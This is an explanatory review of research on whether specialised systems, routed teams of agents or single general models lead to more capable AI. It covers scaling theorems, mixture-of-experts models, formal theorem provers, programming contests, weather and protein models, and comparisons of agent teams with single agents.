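Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* that the squared error of one ordinary network falls at a rate that depends on d, with D affecting only the constant factors. Their network contains a sub-network that is in effect a router, because it works out which region of the manifold an input belongs to.

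Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. (This is Wenjing Liao; the first author of the position paper is Junwei Liao.) They write the function that the network has to learn as a sum over regions:

f(x) = Σ fₙ(φₙ(x)) · 1[x is in region n]

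Here φₙ converts the input into d local coordinates, fₙ gives the answer within region n, and the last factor is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The position paper's formula for routed specialists has the same form, except that the last factor is 1 when the router picks specialist n and 0 otherwise. Havrilla and Liao fit all the pieces into one transformer.

They also tested the prediction by training language models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple stories. The error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.10 and 0.15. These were within about 0.02 of the values predicted from the estimated intrinsic dimension, which was around 16 for the web text. The models represent each word or word fragment with 768 numbers, and a learner that treated all 768 as independent dimensions would have a predicted exponent of about 0.003. The test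 is not fully independent, because they estimated the intrinsic dimension from a trained model's own representations. Even so, the models' error fell much faster with more data than it would for a learner that finds no structure. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) had earlier explained in the same way how error falls as networks grow.

This removes the specialists' advantage in the worked example's table. Ten separate four-dimensional manifolds are still four-dimensional when taken together. A single network that tells them apart has N/10 examples of each task, as the specialists do, and its error falls at the same rate. Neither theorem guarantees that ordinary training finds the best network, but the argument for specialists also relies on successful training.

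Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, make a stronger case for modularity. They consider tasks whose inputs really vary in many dimensions, but whose answer is a sum of simpler functions that each depend on only a few. Using a simplified model of learning, they prove that the number of examples a network needs grows exponentially with the input dimension if it has no modules, but does not depend on the dimension if it is suitably modular. They note that a modular architecture is often not enough in practice, because training may fail to match the modules to the parts of the task. They design a training rule to fix this and test it on sums of sine waves and on images assembled from several smaller ones. Their modules belong to one network, so the result supports modular structure but not separate systems.

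### Tasks that help one another

Each specialist in the derivation learns only from its own share of the data. This does not hurt its performance if data from the other tasks would not help it learn its own.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a case in which training on easier tasks helped networks learn a hard one. Small networks received strings of bits and had to decide whether the number of 1s among sixteen particular bits was odd or even. Some also trained on four easier tasks, each requiring the same decision for four of the sixteen bits. Of 40 networks with the broader training, 27 learned the hard task. None of the 40 trained on the hard task alone had learned it after two billion examples. The successful networks probably learned the four easier tasks first and then combined the answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived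 and note that narrow training works well in many fields, such as self-driving cars.

The effect in language models can be much smaller. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model given reinforcement learning only in mathematics with one given it in several fields. On 30 mathematics competition problems, with 64 attempts at each, the broader model did better on 16, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) offers the general explanation that related tasks can reuse the same capacity in a model, while weakly related tasks compete for it.

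Liao and colleagues allow for related tasks with an overlap parameter γ, which runs from 0 for no shared structure to 1 for complete overlap. They multiply the average-trap penalty by 1 − γ. Overlap can therefore reduce the single model's penalty to zero but can never give it a benefit, so the formula cannot represent the result that Michaud and colleagues found. For a target error ε, they give the specialists' need for data relative to the single learner's as

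K^d · ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

They conclude that the specialists keep their advantage at any overlap below 1, but this is true only if the target error is small enough. With the numbers from the worked example and a target error of 0.1, the specialists need more data than the single learner once γ exceeds 0.75.

### What happens when the router is wrong

The calculations so far assume a perfect router. Liao and colleagues define routing error as the chance of choosing the wrong specialist multiplied by the extra loss that results, averaged over inputs. A router that is wrong 5% of the time, with an average extra loss of 0.4 per mistake, adds 0.02 to the error.

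Both factors tend to grow with the number of specialists, K. With more specialists, a neural-network router has more options to distinguish, and in Liao and colleagues' analysis the bound on its error rate grows as √(K/M), where M is the number of training examples. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 multiplies this by ten unless the router gets a hundred times as many examples. Routers made of decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple questions, fare better because their bound grows only with powers of log K. The bound for neural routers also depends on the number of parameters in the router, which Liao and colleagues treat as a constant. Even for a small router with a thousand parameters and ten specialists, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are tens of millions of examples.

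Sending a task to the wrong specialist does more harm as specialists become narrower, because they know less about each other's work. Liao and colleagues assume that the tasks depend on entirely separate features of the input, so the wrong specialist receives almost nothing useful. Agents built on the same foundation model would often give a reasonable answer even to a task meant for another agent. Routing mistakes would then do less harm, but choosing a specialist would also matter less.

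Liao and colleagues conclude that total error is U-shaped in the number of specialists, K. With too few, each has too much to learn, and with too many, routing errors dominate. Their formula doesn't produce this shape by itself. They label its first term, K·C/N^(1/d), as decreasing with K, but it increases unless dividing the work more finely also lowers d.

A made-up example shows how the U can arise. Suppose K specialists split 20 dimensions and a billion training examples equally, so that d = 20/K for each, and the router adds an error of √(K/10,000). The total error, which is the specialists' average error plus the router's, is 0.355 for one general learner without a router, 0.149 for two specialists, 0.031 for five and 0.045 for twenty. Six or seven specialists give the lowest total. If each task had four dimensions however finely the designer divided the work, adding specialists would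 only increase the error.

Routers for real language models have had limited success. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods on 21 datasets using 33 models. Several recent methods, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The average scores collected in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) are 68.0 for the best single model and 71.9 for the best router. Picking the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have scored 73.1, so even a router that always recognised the task would have gained only about five points over the best single model.

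A chooser that knew in advance which models would answer each question correctly could have scored much higher, at 91.6. That figure is inflated, because some of the 33 models will be right by luck. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) extends the comparison to 21 routers on five benchmarks and attributes much of the remaining gap to routers failing to learn which model will get a particular question right. Routing may be easier between specialists with clearly separate jobs than between these models, whose abilities overlap.

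### Mixture-of-experts models

Routing has been most successful inside single, jointly trained models that use the mixture-of-experts design. In each routed layer, the gate scores the experts for each token (a word or part of one), and only the few with the highest scores run. The layer then adds their outputs, giving more weight to those from higher-scoring experts. If three experts score 2, 1 and −1 and the layer uses the top two, the usual formula gives those two weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

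A mixture-of-experts design separates a model's total size from the work it does on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of billions of parameters but uses only tens of billions for each token. Wang and E (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, proved that such a network can split a problem on a manifold into local problems, with an expert for each. A dense network, which uses all its parameters on every input, can also do this, but it needs more active parameters, by a factor roughly equal to the number of experts.

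The gain is therefore in computation. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived a bound in which error falls with more data at the same rate as in a dense network, a rate again set by d. Routing adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. The bound describes the worst case, so real models may do better. In the experiments in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), models that used a smaller fraction of their experts reached a lower loss at all five computing budgets.

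The U-shaped curve also has a parallel in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). Researchers increased the number of experts from 64 to 512 and shrank each one to keep the computation per token constant. Experts of intermediate size gave the best results.

Most of the experts do not each specialise in a subject, as the position paper's specialists do. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites work by Olson and colleagues in which routing matched human subject areas only weakly. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats an earlier test on a newer model and again finds that most experts receive text from each kind of source roughly in proportion to how common that source is, or less. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) identifies experts in late layers that handle very narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Experts do show some preference for subjects, however.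 *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that every field tested had experts with more than the usual share of neurons devoted to it.

Liao and colleagues cite the success of mixture-of-experts models as support for their theory and say their proposal goes further in three ways. First, their agents have separate parameters and can reason over many steps, while an expert is a fixed part of one pass through a network. Second, agents can pass work along any network without loops. Liao and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts routing as a single step from router to expert. Third, an agent system can retry, use tools and look up information while it decides where to send work, instead of relying on a gate fixed in advance by training.

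The single-step description leaves out much of what mixture-of-experts models can represent, because these models stack many routed layers. Wang and E proved that a model with n experts per layer, and a number of layers proportional to L, can represent a function with n^L separate pieces. With n = 8 and L = 10, that is about a billion pieces.

For networks of agents, Liao and colleagues replace the sum of errors with

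C(G) · (N/K)^(−1/d)

where C(G) adds up how strongly the final loss responds to a small error in each agent's output. In a chain of ten agents that each magnify incoming errors by half, C(G) is about 113. If each agent halves them, it is about 2. The theorem requires only that C(G) is finite, which leaves open whether a real chain is reliable. It also keeps the same comparison with a single learner that finds no structure, so the richer connections don't repair that assumption.

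### What the theorems establish

Under their assumptions, the derivations show that specialists can learn efficiently when tasks are separate, each task has a simple structure and a router can recognise each task. They do not show that a single model learns less efficiently, because only the specialists receive the task information and the low-dimensional structure. If the single model receives both too, specialists can still do better when it is too small for its tasks, and they can use less computation by leaving most parameters idle. Mixture-of-experts models already reduce computation this way within one jointly trained network.

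## Did specialised theorem provers, code generators and analysis tools lead to more general systems?

The theorems leave both routes to general AI open. In practice, researchers in mathematics, programming and scientific analysis built strong specialised systems before general models could do the same work. General models have since replaced those systems in olympiad mathematics and programming contests. They still rely on specialised software to check formal proofs, and specialised models remain the main AI tools for forecasting hurricanes.

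### How AlphaProof searches for proofs

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's specialised system for proving theorems in Lean, a formal language in which mathematical statements and proofs are computer code. Lean includes a proof checker, a small program that mechanically verifies each step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof works.

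The state of an unfinished proof lists the available facts and the remaining goals. A tactic is a short command that changes the state, for example by splitting a goal into two cases. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter neural network reads the state, suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and continues from the new states, concentrating on the branches that look best. At each state, the search needs only one tactic that leads to a proof, but it must prove every goal that tactic leaves.

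AlphaProof learned mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training adjusts its parameters to make successful choices more likely. It loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. For example, a tactic that splits a goal into parts needing 12 and 5 more tactics scores −13, while one that splits it into parts needing 9 and 8 scores −10, although the total work is the same. The rule therefore rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

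This training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini, Google's general model, translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even wrong translations were useful, because AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove them. The main phase of training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

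AlphaProof can also keep learning while it works on a hard problem. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. On problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it solved 27.9% with two minutes of search on one chip per problem, and 56.1% with 500 chip-days of extra training per problem. Doubling the score took about 360,000 times as much computing. The best earlier system that Hubert and colleagues list solved 5.3%.

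In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Several required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of extra training on each. Only five human contestants had solved the hardest of the three. AlphaGeometry 2, the successor to the geometry program described earlier, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

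Two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and a general model together scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People routed the geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2 and translated the rest into a form that AlphaProof could read.

### General models at the Olympiad

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or a separate geometry program, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

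Google still gave the model some specialised preparation through extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and general hints about IMO problems. Google's general models had also improved during the year. The result shows that a general model with this preparation could beat the specialists of 2024, but not how much the preparation contributed. A disadvantage of the new method was that people had to read and grade the 2025 proofs, whereas Lean had checked those of 2024 automatically.

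By July 2026, the contest was too easy to separate the best systems. Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four more systems and reported full marks for all of them. Three came from the general AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. The organisers graded the Huawei and Xiaohongshu entries, but AI agents based on Claude graded the other four, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

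### General and specialised provers in Lean

The Olympiad results come from systems that worked in different languages, so general models could be better at mathematics but worse at writing formal proofs. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by having both general and specialised systems write proofs in Lean.

LEAP is a scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training as a Lean prover. LEAP first prompts the model to write an informal proof, translate it into Lean and correct any errors that Lean reports. If this fails, the model proposes smaller statements, called lemmas, and Lean checks that together they would imply the theorem. LEAP then uses a separate prompt to have the model judge whether the lemmas make the problem easier, and works on each lemma in the same way. It stores the lemmas in a graph, so a lemma proved for one approach can be reused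 in others.

Kung and colleagues tested several systems on 60 Olympiad-style problems, 30 in a basic set and 30 in an advanced set. The table gives the percentage each system solved.

| System | Main components | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised Lean model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Hilbert | Goedel-Prover-V2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6 | 6.6 |
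| Aristotle | Specialised proving system | 76.7 | 20.0 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General coding agent, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7 | 43.3 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro in a Lean scaffold | 83.3 | 56.7 |

The two models on their own had 128 separate attempts at each problem without feedback, while the larger systems had two long runs. LEAP has a large lead on the advanced problems over Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, but the two systems also differ in size, computing and scaffold, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of general versus specialised training. The scaffold mattered a great deal. When Numina-Lean-Agent used only Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as LEAP, it solved 43.3% of the basic problems and 23.3% of the advanced ones.

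Another experiment in the same study helps to explain why the general model gained so much from a scaffold. Kung and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each basic problem, then up to 20 rounds of corrections using Lean's error messages. Gemini solved 36.6% of the problems this way, compared with 20.0% in 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 6.6% with corrections, compared with 10.0% in separate attempts. It was trained to write Lean proofs but was poor at using feedback to repair them. Giving Gemini a correct proof in ordinary language did not increase the share of problems it solved in 128 attempts, so mathematical ideas were not its main difficulty.

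Developers still build specialised provers. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's Lean prover, AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam, eight of them within the exam time. LEAP and Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12. LEAP's reported running time was 822 minutes, against 2,682 for AxiomProver, but the systems used different models and settings. Some developers have blurred the distinction between specialised and general systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained the model itself to make tool calls. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems.

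Geometry is an exception in the table. No system solved more than about one in six of the geometry problems in either set, because Lean's mathematical library has little support for olympiad geometry. General models can solve such problems in ordinary language, as the perfect scores of 2026 show. A system's performance therefore depends partly on the language and library it has to use.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

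In September 2026, agents running an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task was to turn known mathematics into a form that Lean could check. Anthropic describes the model as a general-purpose internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The agents worked from a plan that divided the proof into smaller theorems, each described in ordinary language so that they could find and reuse it. They took a little under two weeks and produced about six billion output tokens.

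This is the strongest case for general models in formal mathematics, because Anthropic states what kind of model it used. The work still depended on specialised parts. Lean checked the result, and the agents built on definitions in Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that AlphaProof also learned from.

The same month, OpenAI's agents solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed they predict becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model found the proof and that Lean certified it. The agents reached the result about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying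 it.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic published computer-checked proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis stated that any method of solving 3-SAT needs a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. OpenAI's model found a faster method on 16 October, and OpenAI verified the proof in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic's model reached an almost identical proof on the same day, Geekweek reports in *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

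Both companies published explanations in ordinary language as well as Lean versions, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a somewhat weaker limit on the running time than its paper does, but the limit is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, as Root.cz notes in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

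A month later, Anthropic published a 70-page proof that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, had been open since 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the paper's statement that an internal research model discovered the result. Anthropic then used two independently written checkers to verify the Lean version of the proof.

These discoveries are weaker evidence for general models than the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude and GPT are families of general models, but "internal research model" could mean a model with a lot of extra training in mathematics. The change in how developers used Lean is clearer. AlphaProof worked inside Lean from the first tactic, and its search could continue only from steps that Lean accepted. For the Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT results, the Lean verification came after the models had found a proof.

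### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system that used hand-built contest strategies with a later model that did not. Both descended from o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. To build the first system, o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming problems and added a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

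The IOI has six problems, each divided into subtasks that earn points separately. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. The hand-built strategy had five steps:

1. OpenAI's researchers split each problem into its subtasks, following the contest's scoring guide, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. The strategy kept 256 inputs per subtask.
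3. Software ran every candidate on these inputs and put candidates with identical outputs in the same group.
4. It scored the groups, with penalties for errors and for failing the public tests. Engineers had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier contests.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask and moving between subtasks in turn.

Grouping helps because correct programs must agree with one another, while wrong ones often fail in different ways.

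In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, better than about half of the human contestants. Choosing 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the score would have been 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written many correct programs that the strategy did not select.

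OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning. Given each problem whole, o3 wrote about 1,000 solutions to it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The model scored 396, above the gold threshold.

OpenAI also simulated contests on CodeForces, a programming website that rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. These ratings show how much each addition contributed.

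| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The simple filter accounts for more than half of the improvement from o1 to the full o1-ioi system. o3 is rated 510 points higher than that system, so by the usual rating formula it would finish ahead in about 95% of contests.

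This is good evidence that more training can make a hand-built strategy unnecessary, but OpenAI changed several things at once. It trained o3 with more computing power, and the version that took the IOI test also had newer training data. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with the old strategy added. People still chose how many programs o3 should write and which 50 to submit.

When a program was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second one that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. OpenAI's engineers had not prescribed this method, which does much the same job as the test inputs in the hand-built system. It still relies on an outside program to run the code.

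The gains also extended beyond contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, and neither model used a specialised strategy for choosing among answers. A contest strategy built around subtasks and submission limits could not have carried over to these problems.

Hand-built strategies can still help less capable models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. They generated many candidate solutions, grouped them by output, ranked them and submitted them in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes an approach that combines specialised training with repeated correction of the model's answers.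 The developers used the 2025 contest to choose their methods and tested the models on the 2026 contest as well. Both projects suggest that developers without the strongest model can still use specialisation to catch up on one kind of task.

### Factoring large numbers

Factoring large numbers is still a job for specialised software. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard it is to find the two large primes whose product is a given number. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers. In 2020, researchers set a record by factoring an 829-bit number with CADO-NFS, an open-source factoring program. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number, which Cook's *New RSA number factored* described as the largest up to then. Scientific American reported at the time that Lu had given very few details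 of the method, so the announcement did not show what part AI had played.

A language model could in principle do the arithmetic for factoring itself, one token at a time, but this would be far too slow and prone to error. Better language models are therefore likely to keep using factoring software, and to improve it or write new versions of it.

### Hurricanes and proteins

The hurricane model in Google DeepMind's WeatherNext series predicts a storm's path, strength and wind structure. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Google DeepMind (2026) equates this improvement to roughly a decade of progress in meteorology. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), several of them from the US National Hurricane Center, published the model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*.

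In weather forecasting, a new type of specialised system overtook older ones. Traditional forecasting programs calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics. Neural weather models instead learn from records of past weather how one state tends to lead to the next. They still depend on the older approach, because the records they train on usually come from a physics-based program that fills the gaps between observations. Google DeepMind compared its model with earlier forecasting models, so the result does not measure how far behind a general language model is.

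Specialised models have been very successful at predicting protein structure too. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the position of each atom in a folded protein from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. A general agent that needs a protein's structure can call AlphaFold and use the result, much as a biologist would.

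### Why specialists last in some fields

Fast checking is part of the explanation. Lean can accept or reject a proof within seconds or minutes, and a computer can run a program on test cases just as quickly. General models can then correct their mistakes and try again, as Gemini did in LEAP and o3 did in programming contests. A three-day weather forecast is also easy to check, but only after three days. Developers can score a weather model against past storms during training, but they can't use the outcome of the next storm to correct its forecast in advance. Confirming a protein's structure usually takes a laboratory experiment.

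Factoring shows that checkability cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone can quickly check a factorisation by multiplying the two primes, but finding those primes still takes specialised software. The type of data and calculation involved explains all the cases better. Proofs and programs are text, and foundation models learn from large amounts of both. A weather forecast is a very large table of numbers for temperature, wind and pressure at points around the globe, while factoring takes a huge number of exact calculations. Language models are poor at both tasks, which specialised programs do efficiently.

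Neither specialised nor general systems consistently take less time or money to run. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each IMO problem it solved in 2024, while Deep Think kept within the contest's 4.5-hour limit in 2025. But general models can be very expensive. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. That would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used for a similar estimate. Time and money probably matter more in weather forecasting, because forecasters need new predictions several times a day and often want many versions of each one to estimate the uncertainty.

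If data type is the main reason, the position of specialised models could change, because a developer could train a foundation model on weather records and protein structures as well as text. It is an open question whether such a model would match a specialised one at a reasonable cost, and these cases don't settle it.

### Specialists joined, replaced or kept as tools

Joining specialised and general systems has worked well within mathematics. Hilbert solved 36.6% of the basic Lean problems, more than either of the two models it combines. Some of that gain comes from its repeated search, which neither model had when tested alone. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument in ordinary language for problem 728 from the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls problem 728 the first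 recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

Tomašev and colleagues would expect such results, since the systems had complementary skills. But none of the combinations became general. AlphaProof covered algebra and number theory, and adding AlphaGeometry 2 only added geometry. Each combination also included a general language model, which interpreted the problem or suggested the approach. The results therefore give little support to the idea that narrow services could add up to general intelligence without a broad model among them.

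In olympiad mathematics and programming contests, the clearest pattern is that general models replaced specialised systems, which supports the view that general AI could arise from a single, broadly trained model. The general models still used some of the specialised systems' methods. Google trained Deep Think on theorem-proving data, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as AlphaProof's developers had. Specialised work therefore contributed to more general systems mainly through training methods and data, and much less through finished components.

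The use of Lean supports a third possibility, in which a general model continues to use specialised programs as tools. How much it depends on them varies. Without Lean, OpenAI's agents could still have found their Navier–Stokes proof, though people would have had to check it. A general model factoring a large number would depend on its tool far more, because the tool would do the whole calculation. The hurricane model fits this pattern less closely, because its main users so far are human forecasters, who weigh its predictions against those of other models before issuing a warning.

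## When do tools and teams of agents outperform one model?

Contest results compare whole systems, so they rarely show which part produced a gain. To measure what tools or extra agents add, researchers have to compare systems built on the same model and control for computing, because a team of five agents reads and writes far more than one agent that answers once. Teams lose much of their apparent advantage when the single agent gets a similar amount of computing, but they still do much better on some tasks.

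### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the exam's text-only questions, with and without basic tools such as web search and a code interpreter. Tools raised GPT-5's score from 23.4% to 35.1% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 11.7% to 19.8%. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

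Weaker models gained little on the exam. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, went from 3.2% to 4.7%. Llama-3.3-70B gained less than one point on the exam but ten points on FRAMES, a test of factual questions that require several pieces of information. A search engine can supply a missing fact but probably helps less when a model cannot do the reasoning.

Tools also made the models slower and more expensive. Across the exam and FRAMES, GPT-5's average cost per question rose from 6.2 to 30.2 cents, and its average time rose from about 4 to 20 minutes. Su and colleagues did not test GPT-5 without tools at 30 cents per question, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing.

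### What a fair budget changes

A simple way to use more computing with one model is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of agent teams to see how often the teams could beat this kind of baseline. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated the question were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among the same five agents before they read each other's answers was right 74.7% of the time and used less computing than the debate.

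Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a sampled baseline. In 53 of these, the team did no better than that baseline.

Debate can lower accuracy because agents also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. Debate then lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever it starts above

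a / (a + b)

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the limit is 75%, so agents that start at 80% accuracy drop to 78% after one round. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many agents already agree, which is unlikely in a real debate.

Reading one another's messages is also expensive. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

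KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers from one agent, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. With five agents, two rounds, and questions as long as answers, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers.

### When messages add information

Some questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born, require a chain of facts. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team on such questions. They gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before its final answer. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully.

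Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can leave out relevant information from C, but it cannot add any. An ideal single agent could always write the same message to itself and then answer as the second agent would.

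The theorem describes an agent that makes perfect use of what it reads. Real models miss details in long or cluttered texts, so a team whose members each read one part can do better. Teams can also appear better because of faulty budget controls. With a budget of 500 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on FRAMES as a single agent and 66.0% as a team that worked in sequence. But in a single call, Gemini models produced much less visible reasoning than the budget requested, while a team's several calls produced more.

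The theorem also assumes that the single agent can read everything. If each agent has evidence that the others lack, messages can add information, though the agents may not use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a four-choice question among agents running an open-weight model, their debate scored below random guessing.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

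- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final component joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task directly until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send each other messages.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks that three of these arrangements completed.

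| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis gained by far the most from using a team. The task resembles the financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example, which left open whether a team would do better than one agent with all the tools. In the tests, the orchestrator assigned news and regulation to one agent, company filings to another, and the effects on operations to a third. A single agent worked through its sources one after another and covered them less thoroughly.

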